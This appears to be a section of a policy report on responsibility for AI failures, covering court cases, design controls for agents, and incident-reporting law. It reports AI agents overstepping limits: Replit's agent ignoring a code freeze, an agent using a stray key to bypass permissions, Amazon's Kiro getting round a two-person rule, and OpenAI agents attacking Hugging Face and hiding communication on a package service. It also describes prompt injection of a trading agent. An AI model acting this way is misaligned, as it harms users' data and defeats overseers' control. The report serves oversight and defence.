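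### The case against responsibility gaps

Some philosophers think people can deal with AI failures using existing ideas. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice. We blame people, ask them to explain themselves and expect them to put things right, and one of these can be appropriate when another is not. Parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may not deserve blame, but it isn't strange for them to apologise and pay for the window.

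Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when one occurs. Someone who knowingly uses a risky tool is usually responsible for the harm it does, and it is not obvious why a more autonomous tool should change that. He also asks why a gap would matter, and argues that the main worries about its consequences are weaker than they seem.

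The cases mostly support the sceptics on blame. At Replit, Uber and Michigan's unemployment agency, people made identifiable decisions that led to the harm, and many of those decisions can fairly be described as negligence or a failure to do one's job. A truly unforeseeable harm is hard to find among them. But the sceptics' argument is much less help to someone who cannot obtain the logs, identify the deployer or afford a lawyer, because she has no practical way to act on these descriptions even when they fit.

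Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect disagreement about responsibility gaps to an old debate about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. If a company only pays compensation, someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about who deserves resentment may feel that something is missing, while someone who cares more about repair and prevention may see no gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept is defective and should be split into one concept about knowledge and another about control.

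John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but thinks we should sometimes welcome them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which every option wrongs somebody. For example, a doctor might have one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whatever she decides, she may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose might spare her that burden.

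This may benefit the doctor. But the hospital would still have to choose the rule the machine applies, and patients' families could reasonably expect someone to defend it. Danaher's argument also covers only a narrow class of decisions. The choice to send Robodebt notices was not tragic in his sense, because officials could have checked the debts first.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have to rule on responsibility even while philosophers disagree about it. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) quotes a legal review which concluded that regulators and courts think responsibility for even autonomous AI "must remain anchored to human decision-makers". Two cases, one very small and one very large, show what that can mean in practice.

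After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, because the airline did not give the reduction after travel. The correct policy was on another page of the website, which the chatbot linked to in its answer. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

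Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 he held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

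The case strongly supports the sceptics. Rivers applied the existing law of negligent misrepresentation, and the chatbot's autonomy made no difference. His decision gave Moffatt recourse and prevented the airline from shifting responsibility to the chatbot.

The tribunal's ruling against Air Canada did not explain why the airline's chatbot misled Moffatt. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt could win without it. The tribunal did not have to find out who had approved the chatbot, who checked its answers, or whether it had misled other passengers. The airline could have paid the C$812 without answering any of those questions.

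The case was also unusually easy because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the deployer's name was on the website, and the wrong information led directly to a small financial loss. A customer who had no record of the conversation, or who could not identify the owner of the agent that harmed her, would find it much harder to rely on the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

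### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

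In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee, who had settled with the claimants separately, 67% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million.

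The verdict only partly matches the experimental results of Awad and colleagues. The jurors assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the company, but he had been looking for a phone while driving at 62 mph, so this is not clear evidence of bias. Their punitive award also does not look like the leniency that Awad and colleagues feared. One verdict is weak evidence of what other juries would do.

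McGee had done something dangerous, and the jurors held him responsible without excusing Tesla, so he was not a moral crumple zone. When people ask whose fault a crash was, they can easily forget that the driver and the design can both be at fault.

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict, but she refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. The company's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending after supporters filed briefs in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber's coalition argues that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If courts accepted that argument and few manufacturers monitored drivers' attention properly, all of them could defend themselves by pointing to the others.

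In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages divide responsibility for the crash, whereas punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a party with the smaller share may still have behaved very badly. The foundation also argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible, which is a more relevant objection.

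Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, the cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

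If the verdict stands, its punitive damages will punish Tesla for its own conduct as well as settle who pays. The trial also made Tesla defend its design in public. In both respects, the case came closer to accountability than the Air Canada decision did. But it took more than six years, and the verdict did not order Tesla to change Autopilot or identify anyone inside the company who should have acted differently.

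Contracts can also let a vendor that loses in court pass the cost to the company that bought its product. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told IT Brew that vendors may ask their customers to protect them from liability, and advised those customers to negotiate.

The Eleventh Circuit could strike the punitive damages and leave the jury's division of fault in place. Tesla would then owe $42.6 million for its share of the blame for the crash. If the court instead enters judgment for Tesla, only McGee would be left at fault.

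## Turning case findings into system design

Whatever the appeals court decides about Tesla, its ruling won't give engineers a design, so someone still has to turn an investigation's findings into requirements. A requirement states what the system must do in terms that another person can test.

In the invented case of the online shop, an agent paid £240,000 in wrong refunds between a Friday afternoon and a Monday morning. The investigator found that the shop limited each refund but not the total. A good recommendation would be: "When refunds reach £2,000 in a calendar day, the payment system must hold any more until the supervisor on duty approves them." Over those four days, this limit would have capped the loss at £8,000 unless a supervisor had approved more. The shop can test it by sending £2,100 of refunds through a copy of the system and checking that the last £100 doesn't go out. "Supervisors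 should watch refunds more closely" would be a poor recommendation because nobody could check whether the shop had complied.

The shop could instead have told the agent never to refund more than £2,000 a day. That would have been quicker to set up but much less reliable.

### Why a prompt is weaker than a permission

The model inside an agent produces text, including requests to use tools, such as database commands, which the surrounding software carries out. A user's prohibition also reaches the model as text, alongside the task, web pages and error messages. Training makes the model likely to obey the prohibition but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Replit's agent received eleven warnings in capital letters and still changed code during the freeze, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address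 Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

A permission takes effect later, when the command arrives. The database checks which account sent it and rejects a deletion if that account has no right to delete, whether the agent misread or lost the prohibition or was following an attacker's instructions.

The difference matters more as people use an agent more. Suppose an agent obeys a prohibition in 99.9% of the situations where it applies. Over 5,000 such situations, we would still expect five violations.

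Instructions are still worth writing, because no permission can express "be patient with customers who are upset". They may also prevent a lot of harm. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggested this, though the experiments combined standing instructions with ChatGPT's usual software.

Permissions fail when they are too broad or when the agent finds a way around them, as the PocketOS agent did with a key in an unrelated file. They can also fail by allowing an action without limiting its scale. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request worded as routine administration. A daily cap on exported records would have reduced the loss. Access can also continue after it should have ended. Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. Engineers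 therefore need to give permissions an expiry date and make sure that withdrawing access to data also blocks access to any stored copies.

### Approval that an agent cannot inherit

At Amazon, Kiro got past a two-person rule by using an engineer's access. Wang and colleagues point out that it inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the technical permissions. The engineer still counted as one of the people making the decision, despite no longer making it.

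To prevent this, a company can give each agent its own account that can propose changes but not approve them. The system should treat the person who assigned the task as a proposer too, so that somebody else has to approve the change. It should also tie the approval to the exact change and cancel that approval if the agent edits anything afterwards.

The second person may still approve a request without reading it, or pass it to another agent. Emergency roles that are exempt from the rule are another weak point, because staff under pressure will tend to use them. A company can limit the damage by making these roles expire after an hour and having someone review each use the next day.

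### Actions that people can reverse

Engineers can make a risky action safer by having the system carry it out in stages. An agent that changes prices might change them for 1% of products, wait a day and then continue if nobody has found a mistake. For deletions, a holding period like Railway's 48 hours also gives people time to find mistakes.

Researchers are also building ways to rewind an agent's work. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, describes a tool that saves files, running programs and session settings together. If a repair goes wrong, the agent can return to the saved state without starting again.

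Rewinding cannot recall an email or a payment, and restoring yesterday's database also removes the real orders that customers placed today. Saved states also expire. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so a user who noticed damage on the eighth day could have been too late. Rewinding can also hinder an investigation. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* explains that a rollback returns the agent's memory to an earlier state along with the data, so anyone who wants to know what happened should copy the records first.

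To protect backups from the agent itself, a company should keep at least one copy under a separate account that the agent's keys can't access, and should practise restoring it. As Wang and colleagues note, people can undo an action only if it leaves intact what they need to undo it.

### Stopping an agent from outside

People must be able to stop a system without relying on the channel that carries its instructions. Wang and colleagues cite the case of a German man whose Amazon Alexa began playing music at full volume at 2 a.m. while he was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until the police entered his flat and unplugged it.

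For a software agent, the equivalent of the plug is a control that ends the process and cancels the agent's credentials. It needs to do both because the agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops. The control should also cancel any actions still in the queue. An attacker once used deceptive prompts to make a trading agent queue a transfer, and nobody saw the instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

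Stopping an agent halfway through a job can itself cause harm, for example if it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order. Staff may also hesitate if the only switch turns off a whole product. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company had to disable the entire feature. A switch for a single agent or task is easier to use early. Staff should practise using it. After a stop, they should check that everything has stopped, since OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model.

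### Alerts, attention and what happens when nobody responds

An alert has to arrive while the person receiving it still has time to notice, decide and act. In the refund case, the supervisor could receive one when payments reached £1,000, halfway to the limit. If payments often reach that figure on ordinary Saturdays, supervisors will learn to ignore the alert. An alert also fails if it goes to someone who can't stop the agent.

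After the Tempe crash, Uber tried to make sure that its operators watched the road. The NTSB reports that a new camera system sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat has looked away for several seconds. The system also notifies a supervisor, who examines the video.

The exact delay before the chime matters. Vasquez began her last downward glance six seconds before impact, and the car had to be braking fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact. A chime after three seconds would have left her 1.9 seconds, barely more than the 1.8 seconds assumed earlier for an attentive operator and the brakes to respond. A chime after four seconds would have been too late. The notices to a supervisor could have helped more if someone had read them during the shift, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds.

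A camera can show whether a person is facing the road, but not whether they are thinking about it. It is even less useful for monitoring a code reviewer, who may look at the right screen all day whether or not they are paying attention. Planted test requests measure a reviewer's attention more directly.

Designers also have to choose what happens when nobody responds. An agent that has requested a deletion can wait for an answer, but a car moving at 40 mph can't. Uber's original fallback, an alert and a gradual slowdown, was close to useless. Its revised software brakes hard even when braking can only make the collision less severe.

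This fallback has its own risk, because a car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 recorded crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions involved sudden braking.

### Logs that survive the failure

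Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a user's computer that changed the system until the computer no longer worked. If the only log had been on that computer, the user might have lost it too. The software around the agent should log each action before the agent takes it, in a place the agent can't alter, so that the log includes any action that causes a crash.

Besides the records that Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep, an investigator studying intervention needs to know the configuration at the time, the exact text of each approval request, who answered it, and any attempts to stop the agent. These logs can contain customers' private messages, which is a good reason to limit who can read them and how long the company keeps them. But if the company deletes them after a week, they may be gone before a slow failure is discovered.

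### An owner for each control

Controls become less reliable when nobody maintains them. Someone raises a limit for a busy week and forgets to lower it, or an alert goes to an employee who has left. Each control therefore needs an owner, with a deputy for holidays. The online shop could divide the work like this, with a person's name beside each role.

| Control | Who sets it | Who watches it | Who may stop the agent | Who must explain a failure |
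|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily refund limit | Customer-service director | Supervisor on duty | Supervisor on duty | Customer-service director |
| Tests of help-page changes | Head of content | Editor | Editor or supervisor | Head of content |
| Stop switch | IT manager | IT manager, in a monthly drill | Anyone on shift | IT manager |
| Logs | Developer's chief engineer | IT manager | IT manager, if logging fails | Developer's chief engineer |

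Whoever sets a control has to explain its failure. A supervisor may stop the agent, but should not have to answer for a limit that the director set too high. Without this rule, the supervisor could easily be blamed for failures they had little control over.

Uber made a similar division after the crash. It created a separate safety department and made the operational safety and training teams independent of those developing and testing the software. Any employee could now report a concern and request that testing stop, which was more than staff could do before but weaker than having the authority to stop it.

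### Looking for hazards before deployment

A company doesn't have to wait for its own accident to find these requirements. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for failures between people and machines while a system is still on paper. It has five steps:

1. Draw what the person and the machine each do, as two parallel sequences of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
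2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

To make the general list, analysts examine each point in two ways. They ask whether people might ignore the machine's output or use it in ways its designers did not intend. They also ask how often the output is acceptable, whether a small change in the input changes it a lot, and how well it holds up near the limits of the conditions the designers planned for.

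Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary airport where an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, one possible failure is that the controller can't understand the new recommendation in time. Analysts who trace the consequences find that the controller might follow it blindly or, after several such experiences, stop looking at recommendations at all. They also look for causes, and find that unusual data could have made the system perform badly, or that its recommendations might change with every small update. The airport could then warn controllers when conditions are unusual and watch for odd patterns in how often they accept recommendations.

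The example is plausible, but Larwood and colleagues do not test whether their method finds hazards that other methods miss, and they leave the tracing largely to the analyst's judgement. The method also concentrates on exchanges between the person and the machine, so an analyst could apply it carefully to Uber's car and still overlook the decision to remove the second operator.

### Uber's redesign and the simulated crash

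Designing a control is a separate job from showing that it works, and companies often report only the design. Uber did some of both before it returned to public roads in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death.

Uber's engineers changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the classification changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. They phased out the one-second suppression of braking, first testing the effect of a shorter delay. They also let braking build up four times as fast, which cuts the time needed to reach the same maximum allowed braking from 1.4 seconds to 0.35 seconds. The car had only 1.2 seconds between recognising the emergency and hitting Herzberg.

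Volvo's own braking system now stays on. To make that possible, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. Uber also put a second person back in the passenger seat and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, about 290 feet away, and correctly predicted her path. It began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided the collision. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in time using about a third of the braking that Uber allowed, so better prediction would have made the emergency braking unnecessary.

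Uber's simulation is good evidence that the changes address the Tempe crash, but much weaker evidence that the cars became safe, because Uber ran it itself and its engineers already knew what the software had to detect. A stronger test would have used many crossings that the engineers had never seen.

False alarms are an even bigger uncertainty. Uber had suppressed braking because it feared them, and it said that removing the suppression had not increased them. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The simulated crash took place at the original speed of about 44 mph, where hard braking for no reason is more dangerous.

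### Testing a configuration

Wang and colleagues propose a test for software agents that varies only the deployment configuration. The test would also record who else each failure harmed. The results would describe what each configuration allows people to do, without giving the agent an overall score.

They have not run such a test. In one possible version, a user asks an agent to clear a project's temporary files. The testers add a folder called "old uploads" that actually holds customers' documents, and arrange for the agent to choose it for deletion every time.

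| Configuration | Could the user see the mistake? | Stop it? | Undo it? | Who else is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes at once and reports at the end | Only afterwards | No | Only from a backup | Customers |
| Agent asks first but shows only the folder's name | Perhaps, if the user knows the folder | Yes, by refusing | Only from a backup | Customers, if the user approves |
| Agent moves files to a bin for 48 hours | Afterwards, while the files still exist | Yes, before the bin empties | Yes, within 48 hours | Customers, while the documents are missing |

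Forcing the mistake lets testers measure how likely a person is to catch it without waiting for the model to go wrong. They need a separate test with many runs to learn how often the model goes wrong unprompted. If an agent makes no wrong deletions in 50 runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Testers should recruit ordinary users with a normal workload, since a colleague who knows about the planted mistake will read every folder name.

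### What companies changed after their agents failed

Replit's changes are the best documented. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit first released separate databases for testing and live use in beta. According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, the agent now cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The user can also try the changes on a temporary copy first.

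This permission is enforced outside the model and would have prevented the July 2025 deletion, but data can still be lost in other ways. If the agent removes a column while testing, publishing the app also removes it from the live database, once the user approves. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the data in it is lost. Some older apps copied from one another also kept sharing a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

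SaaStr credited Replit with addressing most of the problems but noted that the new planning mode did not seem to enforce a true code freeze. Replit later added a setting for how independently the agent works, which ranges from "Low" to "Max" according to its release notes, *September 19, 2025* (2025). A lower setting does not replace limits on permissions, because even a closely supervised agent can do damage with an account that has too much access.

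Amazon has disclosed less. In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" after the Kiro outage, but it named only one, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If another agent could count, the rule would have the same weakness as before. Amazon's statement gives no results, such as how many requests reviewers have refused.

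OpenAI's evidence for its new monitoring is its own estimate of how early the monitoring would have raised an alarm about the Hugging Face attack. Like Uber's simulation, that estimate was made after the event. A trial that staff don't expect, using agents that try new ways to avoid detection, would be far more convincing. Anthropic's intrusions began with a configuration error, so the first check there is simpler. Before each test, someone other than the person who set it up should try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment.

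None of these companies has published a comparison of failures before and after its changes. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious failures are rare and the models change at the same time. Companies could still publish how often permission limits blocked a harmful command, how long staff took to stop an agent in a drill, and how many planted mistakes their reviewers caught.

### Preparing for a different failure

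Design changes that fix the last failure may not prevent the next one. For example, after OpenAI blocked the known flaws in one service, its agents soon had a new message board.

The less a fix assumes about the cause of a failure, the more other failures it can help prevent. Programming Uber's software to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks helps with those pedestrians. Keeping an object's earlier positions should help with anything the software has trouble classifying. Braking hard in every emergency helps even when the software cannot identify what is in front of it. For an AI agent, a rule against deleting one database is narrow, while a delay on all deletions also covers mistakes nobody has thought of. Companies should try the broad fix first, and keep the old case as a test so that a later update doesn't bring the failure back.

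Broad fixes can create new problems. With both braking systems on, Uber's car needed a rule for handling conflicting commands, and that rule could also be wrong. Safeguards also take time. Uber expected to need four to five years to fully implement its new safety management system.

Controls also make agents less useful. A Replit user who urgently needs to correct live data now has to do it by hand, because the agent can't. If controls become too annoying, people switch them off, as many users of coding agents already do with approval prompts. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict controls for actions that nobody can reverse.

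Even the refund limit has a drawback, because it can delay legitimate refunds. If 500 customers own the faulty kettle and each is entitled to £40, a limit of £2,000 a day would make the last of them wait ten days unless the supervisor noticed the queue and approved more.

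## How case findings enter law and official investigation

The shop in the refund case has a reason to set a limit, because it loses its own money. When the harm falls mostly on other people, as it did with the Dutch benefits office, an organisation may leave a known weakness unfixed for years. Lawmakers can respond by requiring human oversight, making companies report failures, or deciding in advance who will be responsible for them.

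### The EU's duty to provide human oversight

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education, law enforcement or access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

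The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them.

Together, the two articles cover most of what a person needs to intervene: seeing the problem, having the authority and means to act, and, to some extent, undoing the result. They do not mention time. A court might decide that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" in two seconds, but a provider could also give the overseer a stop button and consider its duty done. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch, so Green's objection to oversight rules still applies.

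Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The Dutch risk model would probably count as high-risk under the Act today, and a design that hid the reasons for a score from the official reviewing it would be hard to defend. The Act might not cover Robodebt at all, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 fits that description. General-purpose coding agents such as Replit's are not on the high-risk list unless someone uses them for one of the listed purposes.

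None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly because many of the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow are still unfinished. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, so some older systems may stay outside the rules for longer.

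### Duties to report a failure

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happened. Two US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles.

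| Rule | What has to be reported | Deadline | Near misses | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not covered | The authority must take appropriate measures within 7 days |
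| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered only if a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours | The same as in California | The state's attorney general can seek fines |
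| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in 2025 | A crash above a set severity with an automated system in use at the time or shortly before | 5 days for the most serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | Not covered | NHTSA can investigate, seek a recall, and fine a company that fails to report |

The definitions for the EU and the two states come from Sidhu and colleagues. They note that New York originally planned a much higher threshold (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage) before adopting California's definition.

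Most of the software failures of 2025 and 2026 would not have triggered any of these rules. Nobody was injured when agents deleted the data of Replit's and PocketOS's customers. The attack on Hugging Face was far more serious but also caused no known injury, so a report under California's law would probably depend on the clause about deception. That clause applies only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, and it excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. They could also dispute whether using a package service as a secret message board deceived OpenAI or merely escaped its notice.

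The deadlines are also less strict than they look. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the rule requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. This works for a crash but works badly for a biased risk score, which can harm people for years before anyone compares enough cases to notice.

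Article 73 deals with two problems that have hampered investigators. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, for instance because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer must take over the provider's duties, as Freshfields explains. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. A company that repaired its product within days, as Replit did, would first have to tell them what had happened.

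Some industries, such as critical infrastructure, already have equivalent reporting rules. According to Latham & Watkins, companies in these industries would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and everything else under the existing rules. This saves them from reporting the same event twice, but means that no single authority will receive all the reports about one kind of AI system.

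It is not clear whether Article 73 applies yet. The European Commission had expected it to start in August 2026, and White & Case reads the postponement as limited to Chapter III of the Act, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, whose enforcement role has grown under the Omnibus, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

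NHTSA's order has the longest record, and the San Francisco crash was a hard test of it. Cruise's first two reports under the order left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA could find the omission because it also had the full video, and it had the legal power to penalise Cruise. A regulator that received only a form and had no right to see the company's logs would have had much more trouble finding the omission.

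### Deciding in advance who is responsible

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before a self-driving car goes on the road. Every approved car must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offence for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for things like insurance and seat belts, and they must take over when the car signals them to, provided it gives them enough time.

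This directly addresses the moral crumple zone, because a person who has been told they may stop watching the road can't be prosecuted for failing to watch it. But the protection covers only cars the government has approved as able to drive themselves. Vasquez was supervising a prototype and Joshua Brown was using Tesla's Autopilot, which also requires a driver's attention, so neither would have been covered. The people most likely to be blamed for an automated car are those whose job is to supervise it, and the Act leaves them subject to ordinary law. The Act also helps drivers indirectly by making it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

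The Act also has provisions that might have changed Cruise's behaviour. A company can commit a criminal offence by giving the authorities false safety information or by withholding safety information, and a more serious offence applies if someone dies or is badly injured. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays an injured person first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove what was wrong with the software.

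The Act creates statutory inspectors to carry out investigations. They can enter premises, take evidence and require people to provide information. Their purpose is to find out how to reduce risk, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability from their role.

The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services before then. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the protection or the inspectors work. The Act does not cover software agents, so responsibility for harm they cause depends mainly on contracts and general liability law, as it did for Air Canada.

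### A definition for agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

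The most useful part of the case findings may be a definition of incidents that AI agents cause. Cybersecurity rules treat a computer system as the target of an incident, but in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's own agents were the source. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions did not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

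According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only those, explicit or implicit, that the operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment can therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident, although one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Unlike Article 73, the near-miss category covers cases such as an engineer stopping an agent just before it deletes a company's records.

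"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. The Hugging Face attack meets this definition, but EchoLeak does not, because an attacker's hidden text would have directed Copilot. The distinction is useful because the two problems need different repairs, though it will matter much less to the people whose data has gone missing. An investigator may also have to finish much of the work before knowing which kind of event it was.

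TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* argues that the NIST document is written for the laboratories and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. As examples of how long outsiders can wait, it cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia about. The author is an executive at Mitiga, which sells security products to potential victims, but the delays would matter whoever pointed them out. The NIST document does tell laboratories to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target.

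Several of the practices seem to match what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in how they are isolated. Companies should also check whether similar agents were involved and shut down the affected ones automatically. Before restarting, they should show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and senior leaders should accept the remaining risk. A replay might not have prevented the second message board at OpenAI, because it tests the old route and the agents found another one.

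The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force in lawsuits and insurance contracts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main guidance on incident response, possibly adding a section on AI systems that cause harm without any attack. Some companies may also face binding rules. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

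### The case for an independent investigator

A reporting duty requires someone to tell an authority that something has happened, but somebody still has to find out why. In most of the AI cases so far, the company involved or people it invited have done this.

The outside review of the Hugging Face incident was unusually open for the industry, and its findings embarrassed OpenAI. But OpenAI had limited the review to 7 to 13 July, so it left out the warnings of May and June. The reviewers explained very well what the agents did, but could not explain why people at OpenAI let the agents continue, which is the more important question for anyone studying intervention.

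Cruise's review had a similar gap, because Quinn Emanuel's assignment did not cover whether a remote assistant could have stopped the car. In both cases the organisation under investigation chose what the investigators would examine, so we don't need to suspect them of bias to explain the gap.

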